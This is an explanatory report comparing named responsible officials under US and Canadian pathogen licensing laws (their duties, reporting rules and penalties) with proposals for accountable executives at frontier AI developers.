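# Named responsible officials in pathogen licensing and proposed accountable executives for frontier AI

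## What is a named responsible official?

A named responsible official is an individual whom an organisation must designate, under a law or a licence, to see that it obeys safety rules. Laws on dangerous pathogens rely heavily on such officials. An American laboratory that works with certain viruses, bacteria or toxins must designate a Responsible Official (RO). A Canadian laboratory must designate a biological safety officer (BSO) before the government will issue its licence. In the United Kingdom, licence conditions bind the licence holder, which may be a person or an organisation. Since 2023, some writers on AI policy have cited pathogen licensing as a model for regulating the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and legislators have begun to propose personal duties for those companies' executives.

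### One exposed worker

In November 2025 a monkey bit a worker at Rocky Mountain Laboratories, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) site in Montana. According to Mountain Journal, the bite went through the worker's protective gear and may have exposed them to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus. Three months later the site reported a second possible exposure to the same virus, through a hole in a glove, while someone was changing mouse cages. NIH said of the February incident that staff had followed every reporting and safety procedure and that the public was never at risk. In May, the office of Montana Senator Tim Sheehy (2026) published a letter in which he put the disease's fatality rate at up to 40 per cent and urged the inspector general of the US health department to investigate the site.

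Crimean-Congo virus is on a federal list, so a fixed procedure applied when the monkey bit. Under eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the online text of the federal regulation, an "individual or entity" that discovers a release causing occupational exposure must notify the government immediately by telephone, fax or email. The notice must give the name and estimated quantity of the agent, the place and duration of the release, the number of people potentially exposed and the steps already taken. A written form must follow within seven days. The registered laboratory has this duty, and the RO is responsible for ensuring that the laboratory meets it and all its other duties.

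The bite itself broke no rule, but failing to report it would have. The government can punish a breach of the regulation by suspending or revoking a laboratory's registration, which stops all use of the agents concerned. The health department's inspector general, the office that Sheehy wanted to investigate, can also impose civil fines on "any individual or entity". That wording covers an RO, a head of laboratory or a junior researcher without singling out any of them.

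These rules cover a pathogen only if it is on the federal list. In 2016 a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis grazed her finger with a needle while working on a mouse infected with Chikungunya virus. She told no one in the laboratory until she fell ill several days later, according to NIH documents described in The Intercept's *Student Infected With Debilitating Virus in Undisclosed Biolab Accident* (2022). The university reported the accident to NIH, but the regulation that creates the RO, requires immediate notice and sets fines did not cover the experiment, because Chikungunya is not on the list.

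### How pathogen licensing works

In the United States, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on the federal list) without a certificate of registration or a specific exemption. The health department's own list has 36 numbered entries, including Ebola virus, smallpox and ricin. Another eight, such as the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus, threaten both animals and people, and the health and agriculture departments regulate them together. The two departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which registers and inspects the laboratories.

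A certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, for three years at most. It requires the laboratory to write and follow plans for security, biosafety and incident response, train its people, keep an inventory and admit only individuals whom the government has vetted. Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reported about 300 registered entities in 2016 and 10 suspensions or revocations between 2003 and 2016. They took those figures, together with interviews with three former federal officials, as a sign that the programme made laboratories safer. The figures show that the government is willing to withdraw a registration, but they are much weaker evidence about accidents, because nobody knows how many the same laboratories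 would have had without the programme.

Canada regulates far more broadly. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, in full force since December 2015, applies to everyone who produces, stores, handles or disposes of human pathogens, with stricter requirements for the more dangerous risk groups. The Public Health Agency of Canada's summary of the law, *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act (HPTA)*, describes the danger as "small but significant". Under a 2026 amendment, a Canadian organisation must designate a licence holder representative in addition to the BSO. The representative is an individual who acts for the organisation on licence matters.

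### Answerable and liable

Two distinctions apply in all these systems. The first is between a duty on the organisation and a duty on an individual. If the regulation requires "the entity" to have a security plan and the plan is missing, the university or company is in breach, regardless of which employee failed to write it. If it requires the RO to investigate why a sterilisation procedure failed, a particular person must investigate and can be asked to explain any failure to do so.

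The other distinction is between being answerable and being liable. An answerable person has to give an explanation to an inspector, a board or a senator. A liable person faces a penalty such as a fine, a ban or prison. Many people are answerable without being liable, and the two are easy to confuse when a law "names" someone. Some consequences don't depend on a statute. In 2025 the US government put the director of a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, on administrative leave after a safety incident. An unnamed health department official told Fox News that she had not reported it up the chain of command. Such leave is an employer's decision and doesn't require a finding that anyone broke the law.

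Where the law does impose a penalty, how easily an official can be penalised depends largely on what a prosecutor or regulator has to prove. Under strict liability, they need only prove that the forbidden thing happened, however careful the defendant was. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. The usual UK test for convicting a director of a company's offence is "consent, connivance or neglect", meaning that the director agreed to the offence, knowingly let it happen, or failed in a duty that would have prevented it. Rules for senior managers commonly use a related standard, under which a named person is liable only for failing to take reasonable steps, meaning those that someone in that post could reasonably have taken.

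### Four forms of naming

Laws name responsible officials for different purposes, and a bill's supporters and critics can easily have different purposes in mind. The role takes four main forms.

| Form | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact person | Receives official letters and passes them on | The registered agent whom a US company names to accept legal papers |
| Compliance officer | Runs the safety programme and checks that staff follow it | The RO of a select agent laboratory |
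| Certifying executive | Signs a statement that a report is accurate or that controls work | The chief executive of a listed US company, who certifies its financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 |
| Personally liable executive | Faces a penalty for failures in their own part of the business | A senior manager of a UK bank, whom regulators can fine for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach |

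The forms can overlap. An RO is mainly a compliance officer, but the power to fine "any individual" adds some personal liability. An executive who knowingly certifies a false statement may commit an offence by signing it. By contrast, a contact person, such as a registered agent, may know nothing about the company's work and is often a hired firm that forwards post.

From here on, "accountable executive" means any senior individual whom an AI law or bill would make answerable for a developer's safety duties, whichever of the four forms it uses.

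### Five features of a named role

A title reveals little about what its holder can do. Five features matter more, and the American RO happens to illustrate each of them.

Outside approval means that someone other than the employer accepts or rejects the candidate. The Federal Bureau of Investigation checks the background of every proposed RO, and the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) then decides. If the RO leaves, the laboratory may continue work with select agents only under another approved person, so many laboratories keep an Alternate Responsible Official (ARO) ready. FSAP's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes the ARO as someone appointed and approved beforehand to take over in the RO's absence.

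Authority to act is the power to change what the organisation does. For example, the Federal Select Agent Program says an RO should be able to make or influence budget decisions so that the laboratory repairs its containment equipment. Without that authority, an RO who finds a fault can only complain about it. In its guidance, the program blames senior leadership when an RO lacks authority, and its sample inspection findings include leadership's failure to appoint an RO with real power to act and speak for the entity.

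A duty to report requires the named person to tell the regulator certain things, even against the employer's wishes. For example, an RO who cannot work out why a procedure for killing a pathogen failed must report the failure immediately. The employee becomes a source of information for the government, which may be uncomfortable for both employee and employer.

Personal penalties attract more attention than any other feature of the role, and one example is the inspector general's power, mentioned earlier, to fine an individual. That power exists on paper, but the wording of the regulation doesn't show whether anyone uses it against ROs.

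The fifth feature is that the organisation keeps its full duty to comply, because naming an individual shouldn't excuse everyone else. A registered laboratory must comply with the whole regulation as a condition of its registration, so its managers cannot answer an inspector by saying that compliance is the RO's job. Similarly, the RO may delegate tasks to colleagues but remains responsible for compliance.

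A law can include some of these five features without the others. It could create a personal penalty but give the official no authority, which would more or less make that person a scapegoat. It could also give an official wide authority but no duty to report, so the regulator would learn only what the company chose to disclose. It is therefore useful to check which of the five features a proposal includes and how strong each one is.

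### Frontier developers, and why anyone thought of pathogens

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. American legislators have mostly decided which companies count as frontier developers by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. In the US laws and bills discussed here, a frontier developer is a company that trains models using more than 10^26 operations. Many of these companies have a frontier AI framework, a set of written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from their models. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose their safety practices. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) calls it the first frontier AI safety statute.

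The compute threshold is contentious. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training compute is a poor guide to danger. Their main example was OpenAI's o1-mini of 2024, a fairly small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it had learned to reason at length before answering. They would rather have the law apply to companies, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. The choice of trigger determines which companies would have to name an official. An official named under a company-based rule would also be responsible for the company's work as a whole, including the security of its research secrets and models that fall below the compute threshold.

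*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) listed licensure among several options for making frontier AI developers comply with safety standards. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examined approval regulation, in which a developer needs official clearance for a product, and the grounds on which US courts might strike it down, including free speech and administrative law. Anderson-Samways and Acharya argued for using pathogen licensing as a precedent, partly because select agent rules apply during research, whereas most licensing regimes apply when a product reaches the public. Thieves can steal an AI model before its developer releases it, just as a virus can escape from storage before anyone has made a vaccine from it.

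Two further similarities between pathogen research and frontier AI explain the appeal of applying the named-official model to AI. Both fields have few operators. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted "five to ten firms" at the American frontier, and roughly 300 entities are registered to handle select agents, so a regulator could know every site and named official individually. The feared events in both fields are also rare and very bad. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed harms such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A regulator cannot wait for many such events to learn which companies are careless.

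In both fields, the operator also knows more than the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote of the government's "dearth of technical expertise" in AI. The gap is smaller for select agent inspectors. Anderson-Samways and Acharya judged most of them technically competent, though one former official they interviewed thought inspectors often fell behind the newest research. Anderson-Samways and Acharya expected an AI regulator to find hiring harder, partly because private salaries are so much higher. An insider with a legal duty to report is one possible remedy for the regulator's lack of knowledge.

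*Catching bugs* draws lessons for AI about licences, inspectors, checklists and risk assessment, but it doesn't propose a named official. It mentions the RO as one step in the registration procedure. The case for borrowing the licence therefore doesn't automatically justify requiring a named official, which needs a separate argument.

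## What does the US Responsible Official answer for?

Under 42 CFR 73.9, the RO answers for a registered laboratory's compliance with the entire select agent regulation and for a list of specific tasks, which the government has lengthened twice since 2005. Other laws set the penalties, which apply to anyone who breaks the rules, with no separate scale for ROs.

### How the role grew

The role dates from the years after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans. That year, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for certain "restricted persons" to possess select agents, and in 2002 Congress extended the crime to anyone who possessed them without registration. *Public Law 107-188* (2002), the bioterrorism act passed that June, gave the health and agriculture departments power to regulate the laboratories.

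On 18 March 2005, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) published its own, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). Together, the rules contain three closely matching descriptions of the RO, one each for human, animal and plant pathogens. The descriptions differ mainly in which discoveries the RO must report immediately. For example, the animal list includes foot-and-mouth virus.

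The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsible Official* (2005) originally required an RO to be approved, know the rules, have authority, ensure compliance and see that annual inspections took place.

In October 2012, HHS began requiring the RO to have a physical presence on site. The stated purpose is to let the RO check compliance and respond to incidents there. A presence "merely" by telephone or video does not count, which suggests that some ROs had been doing the job remotely. The rule that added this requirement, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), also divided the list of agents into tiers, with Tier 1 for those that need extra security.

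After that change, the Code of Federal Regulations listed six duties. Three more were added in January 2017, two of which concern inactivation, which means killing a pathogen so that its remains can be studied safely. Material inactivated by a validated procedure falls outside the regulation, so an unregistered laboratory may receive it. If the procedure fails, people without vetting or containment have a live pathogen and don't know it. In 2015 the US army learned that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax spores as dead ones, and the 2017 duties closely fit that kind of failure.

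The table lists the nine items in their current form. The last column shows how many departures from each item inspectors recorded over about ten months, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's training slides, *Regulatory Guidance for New Responsible Officials (RO)* (2021).

| Item | What the RO must be or do | In the rules since | Departures, July 2019 to May 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
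| 1 | Have government approval after a security risk assessment | 2005 | 0 |
| 2 | Be familiar with the regulation | 2005 | 0 |
| 3 | Have authority and responsibility to act for the entity | 2005 | 0 |
| 4 | Ensure compliance with the regulation | 2005 | 3 |
| 5 | Be physically present and able to respond to incidents | 2012 | 0 |
| 6 | Ensure annual inspections of every registered space | 2005, wider since 2017 | 20 |
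| 7 | Ensure that staff have the inspectors general's hotline details | 2017 | 6 |
| 8 | Investigate failures of inactivation | 2017 | 1 |
| 9 | Review inactivation procedures | 2017 | 8 |

Inspectors recorded one more departure, over a report on an agent found in a sample, bringing the total to 39. About half concerned the annual inspections. None concerned authority, but this is weak evidence that every RO had enough of it. An inspector can spot a missing inspection record in a few minutes, but an outsider would find it much harder to tell whether the RO could overrule a senior professor.

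### Approval and authority

The law assigns the security risk assessment to the Attorney General, and the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group carries it out. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official/Alternate Responsible Official Roles and Responsibilities* (2023), applicants send the group Form FD-961, photo identification and fingerprints, and the group runs an electronic records check. The check covers the grounds on which Congress bars people from possessing select agents, along with suspected links to terrorism, violent organisations or foreign powers. It doesn't test the candidate's knowledge of biosafety. As for knowledge, section 73.9 requires only that the RO be "familiar with" the regulation, and it lists no degree, course or years of experience.

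Some people above the RO also need approval. Under the regulation on eCFR, anyone at a private company or private university who has a managerial or executive role over its select agents, or over the staff who use them, counts as controlling the entity and must pass the same assessment as the RO. Government agencies and public universities are exempt. This requirement is the closest the select agent rules come to naming executives, but it only screens them and gives them no safety duties.

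The RO's authority has to come from the employer. The Federal Select Agent Program tells entities to put the RO high enough in the organisation for staff to recognise the RO's authority, and to let the RO give direct input that changes operations, personnel and facilities. As mentioned earlier, the same guidance says an RO should be able to make or influence budget decisions, including those on physical security. "Influence" is a fairly low bar, since an RO arguably meets it if the dean listens to a request for a new steriliser. Section 73.9 doesn't expressly give the RO power to halt an experiment, although it is hard to see how anyone could ensure compliance without it.

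The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) blames senior leadership when an RO lacks authority, and its *FAQ* describes an entity that withholds it as having "failed in one of its primary responsibilities". In FSAP's sample finding, the RO's lack of authority led to breaches of the regulation. At a training session in July 2023, FSAP polled its audience on whether they had the authority to act on behalf of their entity. The regulation requires every RO to have this authority, so FSAP presumably doubted that all of them did.

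### Presence, inspections and reports

FSAP expects an approved RO or ARO to be at the entity during normal business hours and available for emergencies at other times. A campus with several laboratories can count as one location, so the RO doesn't need to be in each building. In one sample finding, an RO and an ARO told inspectors that they had sometimes both been out of town, which left neither able to respond to an incident.

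The annual inspection is internal, and a visit from government inspectors doesn't count towards it. It must cover biosafety, security, incident response and training in every room where the laboratory uses or stores select agents. The RO can delegate the inspection to the university's biosafety office, but must ensure that somebody records the results, corrects each deficiency and documents the correction. The requirement to document corrections dates from 2017.

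The RO must review every inactivation procedure once a year, and again after a failure, a change of method or a change of lead scientist. When a procedure fails, the RO must find out why. The RO must immediately report any failure that remains unexplained or that comes to light after the material has moved to another location. If the RO can explain the failure and the material never left the building, this report isn't required, but the laboratory must still keep a written account of the investigation for three years.

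The regulations also name the RO as the person who must make several other reports. If staff identify a select agent in a diagnostic sample, the RO must file Form 4 within seven calendar days, and for the most dangerous agents must also notify the government immediately. In one of FSAP's examples, a laboratory that had found botulinum-producing bacteria waited ten days to report them. The limit is 90 days for samples sent to test the laboratory's proficiency. The RO must also tell the government immediately when the laboratory ends someone's access to select agents, and give the reasons, which an employer might well prefer to keep private.

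The hotline duty addresses the risk that the RO is the source of a problem. The RO must ensure that staff have contact details for the inspectors general of both departments, so that staff can report safety or security concerns anonymously and without going through the RO.

### One RO per laboratory, and what the RO can hand over

An entity can have only one RO at a time. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) also won't approve one person as RO of two entities, or as RO of one and ARO of another. This restriction is FSAP policy and doesn't appear in section 73.9. It stops a consultant from serving as RO in name only for many entities. Someone who is only an ARO may serve several entities, as long as they can do the whole job whenever they stand in for the RO. An RO may have other duties at the same entity, but FSAP advises against it, especially where the select agent programme is large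 or complex.

One person could hardly do all the work at a big university, so delegation is normal. The Federal Select Agent Program lists risk assessments, written plans, staff training, safety protocols and record-keeping among the duties an RO may delegate. The RO keeps control of the whole programme and responsibility for everything the laboratory submits to the government. The RO also has to know what is going on. An RO who delegates the training records and never looks at them again is still responsible for them but won't know if something is wrong.

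Unlike a colleague with delegated tasks, an ARO stands in with the RO's full authority and so needs the same FBI assessment. Under the regulation, an entity "may" designate an ARO. In practice it more or less has to, because a laboratory without one would break FSAP's rule on presence as soon as its RO went on holiday. The ARO must also be able to do the job when the RO is away. FSAP's sample findings include an ARO who could not open the current biosafety, security and incident response plans during the RO's absence.

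### A torn glove on a Friday evening

Suppose a university researcher is working with plague bacteria, a Tier 1 agent, at half past six on a Friday evening and notices a tear through both gloves. Her laboratory must require approved staff to report any release to the RO immediately, so telling her supervisor isn't enough. She phones the RO, who must be reachable after hours. If the RO is away, the alternate RO (ARO) takes the call and is responsible for what follows.

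The RO must now judge whether this is a release causing occupational exposure. The regulation defines occupational exposure as "reasonably anticipated" contact with the agent through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes, a wound or the air, so the RO doesn't need to wait for a positive test. Meanwhile the staff follow the incident response plan, which must set out roles, lines of communication and emergency medical treatment. Because plague is a Tier 1 agent, the researcher must already be enrolled in an occupational health programme.

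That same evening the RO telephones or emails either APHIS or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the health department's side of FSAP. The duty to notify "immediately" has no exception for weekends. Besides the details described earlier, such as the agent and the number of people exposed, the RO must explain what hazards the release poses.

Form 3, the written report of a theft, loss or release, is due within seven calendar days. ROs submit reports through eFSAP, the Federal Select Agent Program's secure online system. Form 1 covers registration and changes to it, Form 2 covers transfers, and Form 4 covers agents found in samples. After the incident, the laboratory must review its biosafety, security and incident response plans and revise them if necessary. It must keep records of the notice for three years.

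If the RO takes the call, decides that nothing can happen before Monday, and emails CDC then, the laboratory has broken the rule on immediate notice. The RO has also failed in the duty to ensure compliance. FSAP's slides list failing to report a release as an example of a departure from that duty.

Blame is harder to assign if the researcher says nothing until she develops a fever. The laboratory must give notice "upon discovery" of a release, but the regulation doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the laboratory's. The laboratory is responsible for making staff report incidents. An inspector would probably ask whether anyone had trained her to report them, and whether the RO had a record of that training.

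### Fines, crimes and loss of approval

The health department can impose civil penalties under 42 USC 262a, and the agriculture department can do so under 7 USC 8401. The agriculture statute originally capped penalties at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for "any other person", which in practice means an organisation, according to USDA's *Rules of Practice for Certain Adjudicatory Proceedings*. The health department's caps started at the same amounts, and inflation adjustments have since raised both.

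| Who enforces | Individual | Any other person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health department, under 42 USC 262a | $435,272 | $870,549 |
| Agriculture department, under 7 USC 8401 | $435,273 | $870,550 |

eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table* lists the health department's figures, and eCFR's *Adjusted civil monetary penalties* lists the agriculture department's, which are each a dollar higher. Both sets are the 2025 amounts and still apply. The next increase depended on October 2025 price data, which statisticians could not produce because of a government shutdown. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 figures. The Federal Register (2026) dates this instruction, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, to 17 April.

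The health department's maximum penalties apply to each violation, so a laboratory with ten violations could face ten times the maximum for one. In the Friday example, a single late notice could in theory cost the university $870,549 and the RO $435,272.

The inspector general's regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allows a fine against any person "involved in the possession or use" of select agents in violation of the rules. That phrase seems broad enough to include an RO who never handles the agents, though it describes a bench scientist better than a supervisor. The regulation doesn't require the inspector general to prove that the person knew about the violation or was careless. Someone who contests a fine can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the department's appeals board makes the final decision.

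The crimes are much narrower. Section 175b of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* punishes possession by a restricted person, possession without registration, and transfer to an unregistered person, but it has no offence of failing to ensure compliance. Transfer is a crime only if the sender knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is unregistered, and it carries up to five years in prison. The other offences carry up to ten. An RO who sent a culture to a friend's unregistered laboratory could go to prison, but so could anyone else. Ordinary federal offences, such as knowingly lying to a government agency, also apply to ROs.

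In 2001 the House passed H.R. 3160, which would have made it a crime to handle select agents recklessly. Anyone who used or exercised control over an agent with "reckless disregard for the public health and safety" would have faced up to a year in prison, up to ten years if someone was hurt, and up to life if someone died. "Exercises control over" might well have covered a Responsible Official who ignored a known fault. Today's section 175b doesn't include the offence.

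An RO can also lose the government's approval to access select agents. FSAP must revoke approval if the person falls into one of the restricted categories, and it may do so if it decides that this is necessary to protect public health and safety, even without proof that the person broke any rule. The person has 180 days to appeal. The regulation has no separate procedure for removing an RO, but one who lost approval presumably could not continue, because the role requires it. For someone who makes a living as an RO, losing approval may be a more serious threat than a fine.

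A laboratory that loses its RO must notify the government immediately and needs another approved person in the post. The government can also suspend or revoke the laboratory's registration if the RO belongs to a restricted category, or if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the RO of terrorism.

### Does the RO pay for the laboratory's breach?

Nothing in these rules makes an RO liable simply because the laboratory broke them. The fines apply to people who violate the regulation, and the criminal offences cover people who possess or transfer agents unlawfully. US courts have used the responsible corporate officer doctrine to convict executives of some food and drug offences because of the positions they held, but the wording of section 175b doesn't base liability on a person's position.

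Item 4 is difficult because, if the RO has a personal duty to ensure compliance, every breach by the laboratory is arguably also a breach by the RO. For example, a student who leaves a freezer unlocked puts the laboratory in violation, and on a literal reading the RO has failed to ensure compliance. The regulation contains no defence for an RO who took reasonable steps.

There is a good argument for a narrower reading. An RO cannot obtain approval or authority, items 1 and 3 on the same list, alone, so the list can't consist only of duties for which the RO is personally at fault. FSAP also holds the leadership responsible when an RO had no power to act, and it would be odd for the inspector general to fine the RO for the same failure. The narrower reading is fairer, but section 73.9 doesn't guarantee it, so it depends on officials' restraint. An AI law that copied the phrase "ensure compliance"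 would have the same uncertainty.

An individual can register in their own name, without a university or company, and the regulation then treats that individual as the RO. Any breach by the registrant is therefore also a breach by the RO, and the lower maximum penalty for individuals applies. Nearly all registrants are organisations, however, and in the best-known enforcement case Texas A&M University itself paid the penalty.

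## What do Canada's biological safety officer and licence holder representative answer for?

The Canadian biological safety officer (BSO) is an expert who answers for training staff, inspecting laboratories, monitoring compliance and reporting problems. The licence holder, usually an organisation, answers for whether the laboratory obeys the law. The licence holder representative, a role created on 26 March 2026, can act in an organisation's name and needs no scientific knowledge. The American RO does much of the work of both the BSO and the representative.

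### How an applicant designates a BSO

Canada's Parliament passed the *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* in June 2009, but its section on biological safety officers did not take effect until December 2015. Until then, anyone responsible for human pathogens only had to give the health minister the name of a contact person with suitable safety training or work experience.

Under section 36, an applicant must now designate a BSO before the Minister may issue a licence, and the BSO must have the qualifications listed in the regulations. Individual applicants may designate themselves. The designation takes effect when the person gives the Minister written consent or starts to act as BSO, whichever comes first. Someone who does the job therefore has its duties even if they never signed anything, but a university can't make an employee its BSO just by naming them on a form without their knowledge.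 If the BSO stops acting, the licence holder must designate another "without delay" and tell the Minister.

Most of this was already in the Government of Canada's text for 2015 to 2026. The main change in section 36 itself is that the BSO must now use the powers in the regulations as well as carry out the functions. Under the old wording, the BSO "may exercise the powers and shall carry out the functions", so neglecting a function was already a breach but neglecting to use a power was not. The new "must" fits awkwardly with the regulations, under which a BSO "may" demand records. A sensible reading is that a BSO must demand records when the job can't be done without them, though no court seems to have settled the point.

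The amendment also made it part of the applicant's duty to designate someone who is qualified. Previously, a separate subsection limited who could hold the post. The change will make it simpler to penalise an organisation that designates an unqualified person, once the government brings a planned system of fines into force.

### What the BSO knows and does

The Government of Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Regulations* (2015) require a biological safety officer to know the relevant law, the biosafety and biosecurity standards that apply to the licensed work, and enough microbiology for the risks of that work. The knowledge of microbiology must come from some combination of education, training and experience. Canada therefore requires considerably more expertise than the United States, where a responsible official need only be familiar with the regulation.

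Canada requires less vetting of a biological safety officer (BSO), however, than the US Federal Select Agent Program requires of a responsible official. The program must approve the responsible official, but Canada's Act has no separate step in which the government approves the BSO. A BSO needs a security clearance, or an escort who has one, only to enter an area with certain high-risk pathogens or toxins. For a clearance, the Minister must check the person's criminal record, police files and credit, and obtain an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

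The BSO's functions fall into five groups:

- verifying that licence applications are accurate and complete
- communicating with the Minister on the licence holder's behalf
- promoting and monitoring compliance, including through training, periodic inspections and audits
- helping to write and maintain the biosafety manual and operating procedures
- helping to investigate incidents

As part of monitoring, the BSO must tell the Minister without delay if someone inadvertently comes into possession of a pathogen the licence doesn't cover, or if a shipment of a listed high-risk pathogen or toxin is more than 24 hours late. If someone keeps breaking the rules after learning of the problem, the BSO must inform the licence holder in writing, but the Regulations don't require the BSO to tell the government.

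A laboratory worker who suspects a release, infection or theft must tell the licence holder, who must then tell the Minister. The biological safety officer may well write the notification, but the duty to notify belongs to the organisation. Since March 2026, the licence holder has had to notify the Minister when there are reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026). This is a lower standard than before, when the licence holder needed reasonable grounds to believe that an incident had happened.

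Section 38 also allows the Minister to order a biological safety officer (BSO) to hand over any relevant information under the BSO's control, including confidential business information. The BSO must comply, so an employer can't lawfully stop its BSO from answering once the Minister has asked. The power is only useful if the Minister knows there is something to ask about.

Researchers must also tell the BSO before arranging to import, export, receive or transfer a pathogen. Anyone who intends to make a pathogen more virulent, more communicable or more resistant to treatment must notify both the BSO and the licence holder in writing. The only power the Regulations list for the BSO is to require records from people doing licensed work, if the BSO needs those records for the job. They list no power to halt an experiment or veto a purchase.

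A legal condition of every licence backs up that one power by barring the licence holder and anyone doing licensed work from obstructing the BSO. Breaking this condition can have legal consequences for the laboratory. The American section on the RO has no equivalent ban.

None of this helps much if the BSO and the licence holder are the same person, because the BSO's written warnings are then addressed to themselves. In *#DidYouKnow* (2025), the Public Health Agency of Canada recommends that people who appoint themselves as BSO find an alternate biosafety contact for the day-to-day work, though the law doesn't require one.

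### The representative

The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026) added section 36.1 and rewrote much of the rest of the pathogen law. An organisation must now designate an individual as its representative before it can get a licence. The representative is the point of contact for the licence and "may exercise any of the licence holder's powers" and perform any of its duties under the pathogen law.

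Those powers are wide. For example, the representative could designate a new BSO, apply to change the licence or bar someone from the laboratory. Yet the section doesn't require any qualifications or seniority, so an organisation could choose its vice-president for research or a licensing clerk. The section also doesn't stop the organisation from choosing its BSO, in which case one person would again send and receive the warnings.

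A representative is therefore a contact person who "may" perform the licence holder's duties, whereas the BSO "must" perform certain duties. The Regulations don't yet give the representative any duties of their own, although the government now has the power to add some. In *Roles and responsibilities of individuals associated with a Pathogen and Toxin Licence* (2026), the Public Health Agency of Canada describes the representative as an "administrative point of contact" and states that the licence holder "assumes legal responsibility" for compliance.

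As in the United States, naming an official doesn't excuse anyone else. Sections 36 and 36.1 both provide that a designation doesn't limit the obligations of the licence holder or any other person, including the professors. The rule also protects the two named people, because it gives an employer one less reason to appoint a scapegoat.

### Residence in Canada

The Minister may now issue a licence to an organisation only if its BSO and representative are both "ordinarily resident in Canada". The government presumably wants its inspectors and courts to be able to reach both people. Licences issued only under the separate animal health regulations are exempt from the residence rule. The organisation must also be Canadian, and the licence must state both people's names. The Public Health Agency of Canada links the 2026 changes in general to a "rapidly evolving threat landscape".

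If either person stops living in Canada, the Minister may suspend or revoke the licence but does not have to. The procedure gives the laboratory time to find a replacement. The Minister must first hear the licence holder's side, and the decision takes effect 31 days after the licence holder receives notice. A request for review by a three-person expert committee puts the decision on hold. A decision takes effect immediately only if the Minister believes there is a serious and imminent danger to the public. In an emergency, the Minister may also vary a licence for up to 90 days even if someone does not meet the residence requirement.

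### What is in force

The new section 36, the representative requirement, the residence rules and the current criminal penalties have been in force since 26 March 2026. The same bill increased some of those penalties. Existing licence holders had to name a representative without delay. The bill also allowed short extensions when a licence was about to expire and someone did not meet the residence test, but those extensions ended in May.

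Several other amendments can't take effect until new regulations are made, as the Public Health Agency of Canada's *New Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2026) explained that month. They include a duty to report further types of incident, a duty to disclose foreign funding, and a life sentence for knowingly passing sensitive information to a foreign entity or terrorist group. The agency's guidance on roles, dated 26 March, lists the further incident reports among a licence holder's responsibilities, although that section isn't yet law. The guidance adds that the Act prevails if the two conflict.

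The most important pending change for BSOs is a system of administrative penalties, which are fines that officials can impose without a criminal trial. The Government of Canada's list of amendments not in force gives maximums of C$50,000 for an individual and C$250,000 for an organisation. Regulations could apply these penalties to a BSO's duties to notify and provide information. Each day would count as a separate violation, so a BSO who waited ten days to report a missing shipment could in theory owe C$500,000. The Minister could also publish the BSO's name. A BSO who had exercised due diligence would owe nothing.

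### Offences and penalties

For now, a biological safety officer can be fined only through prosecution. Canadian law has two procedures, indictment for more serious cases and summary conviction for less serious ones. Risk Group 2 covers pathogens that can cause serious disease but are unlikely to, while Groups 3 and 4 cover more dangerous ones. The table lists the maximum penalties in the Government of Canada's consolidated text.

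| Offence | Maximum penalty | Can the accused plead due diligence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of the Act or Regulations involving a Risk Group 2 pathogen | $250,000, six months in prison, or both | Usually |
| Any other breach, on summary conviction | $500,000, 18 months, or both | Usually |
| Any other breach, on indictment | $1 million, five years, or both | Usually |
| Failing to take all reasonable precautions and so creating a public risk | Five years | Yes |
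| The same, with wanton or reckless disregard for others | Ten years | No |
| Activity with a prohibited pathogen or toxin, on indictment | $1 million, five years, or both | Yes |
| The same, knowingly | $5 million, 14 years, or both | No |
| Intentional release that creates a public risk | 14 years | No |
| Intentional release that causes or is likely to cause death | Life | No |

The first three rows cover "every person who contravenes this Act or the regulations", which includes BSOs. The smallpox virus is currently the only prohibited pathogen. Each day an offence continues counts as a separate offence.

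Due diligence means taking all reasonable care to prevent the breach. The accused must prove it, whereas under many reasonable-steps rules the regulator must prove that the person fell short. The defence is unavailable for a few ordinary breaches (working without a licence, lying to the Minister, and obstructing or misleading an inspector), but prosecutors must prove that the accused committed these knowingly. The other offences excluded from the defence also require proof of knowledge, intention or reckless disregard, so someone who made an honest and careful mistake should have a defence to everything in the table.

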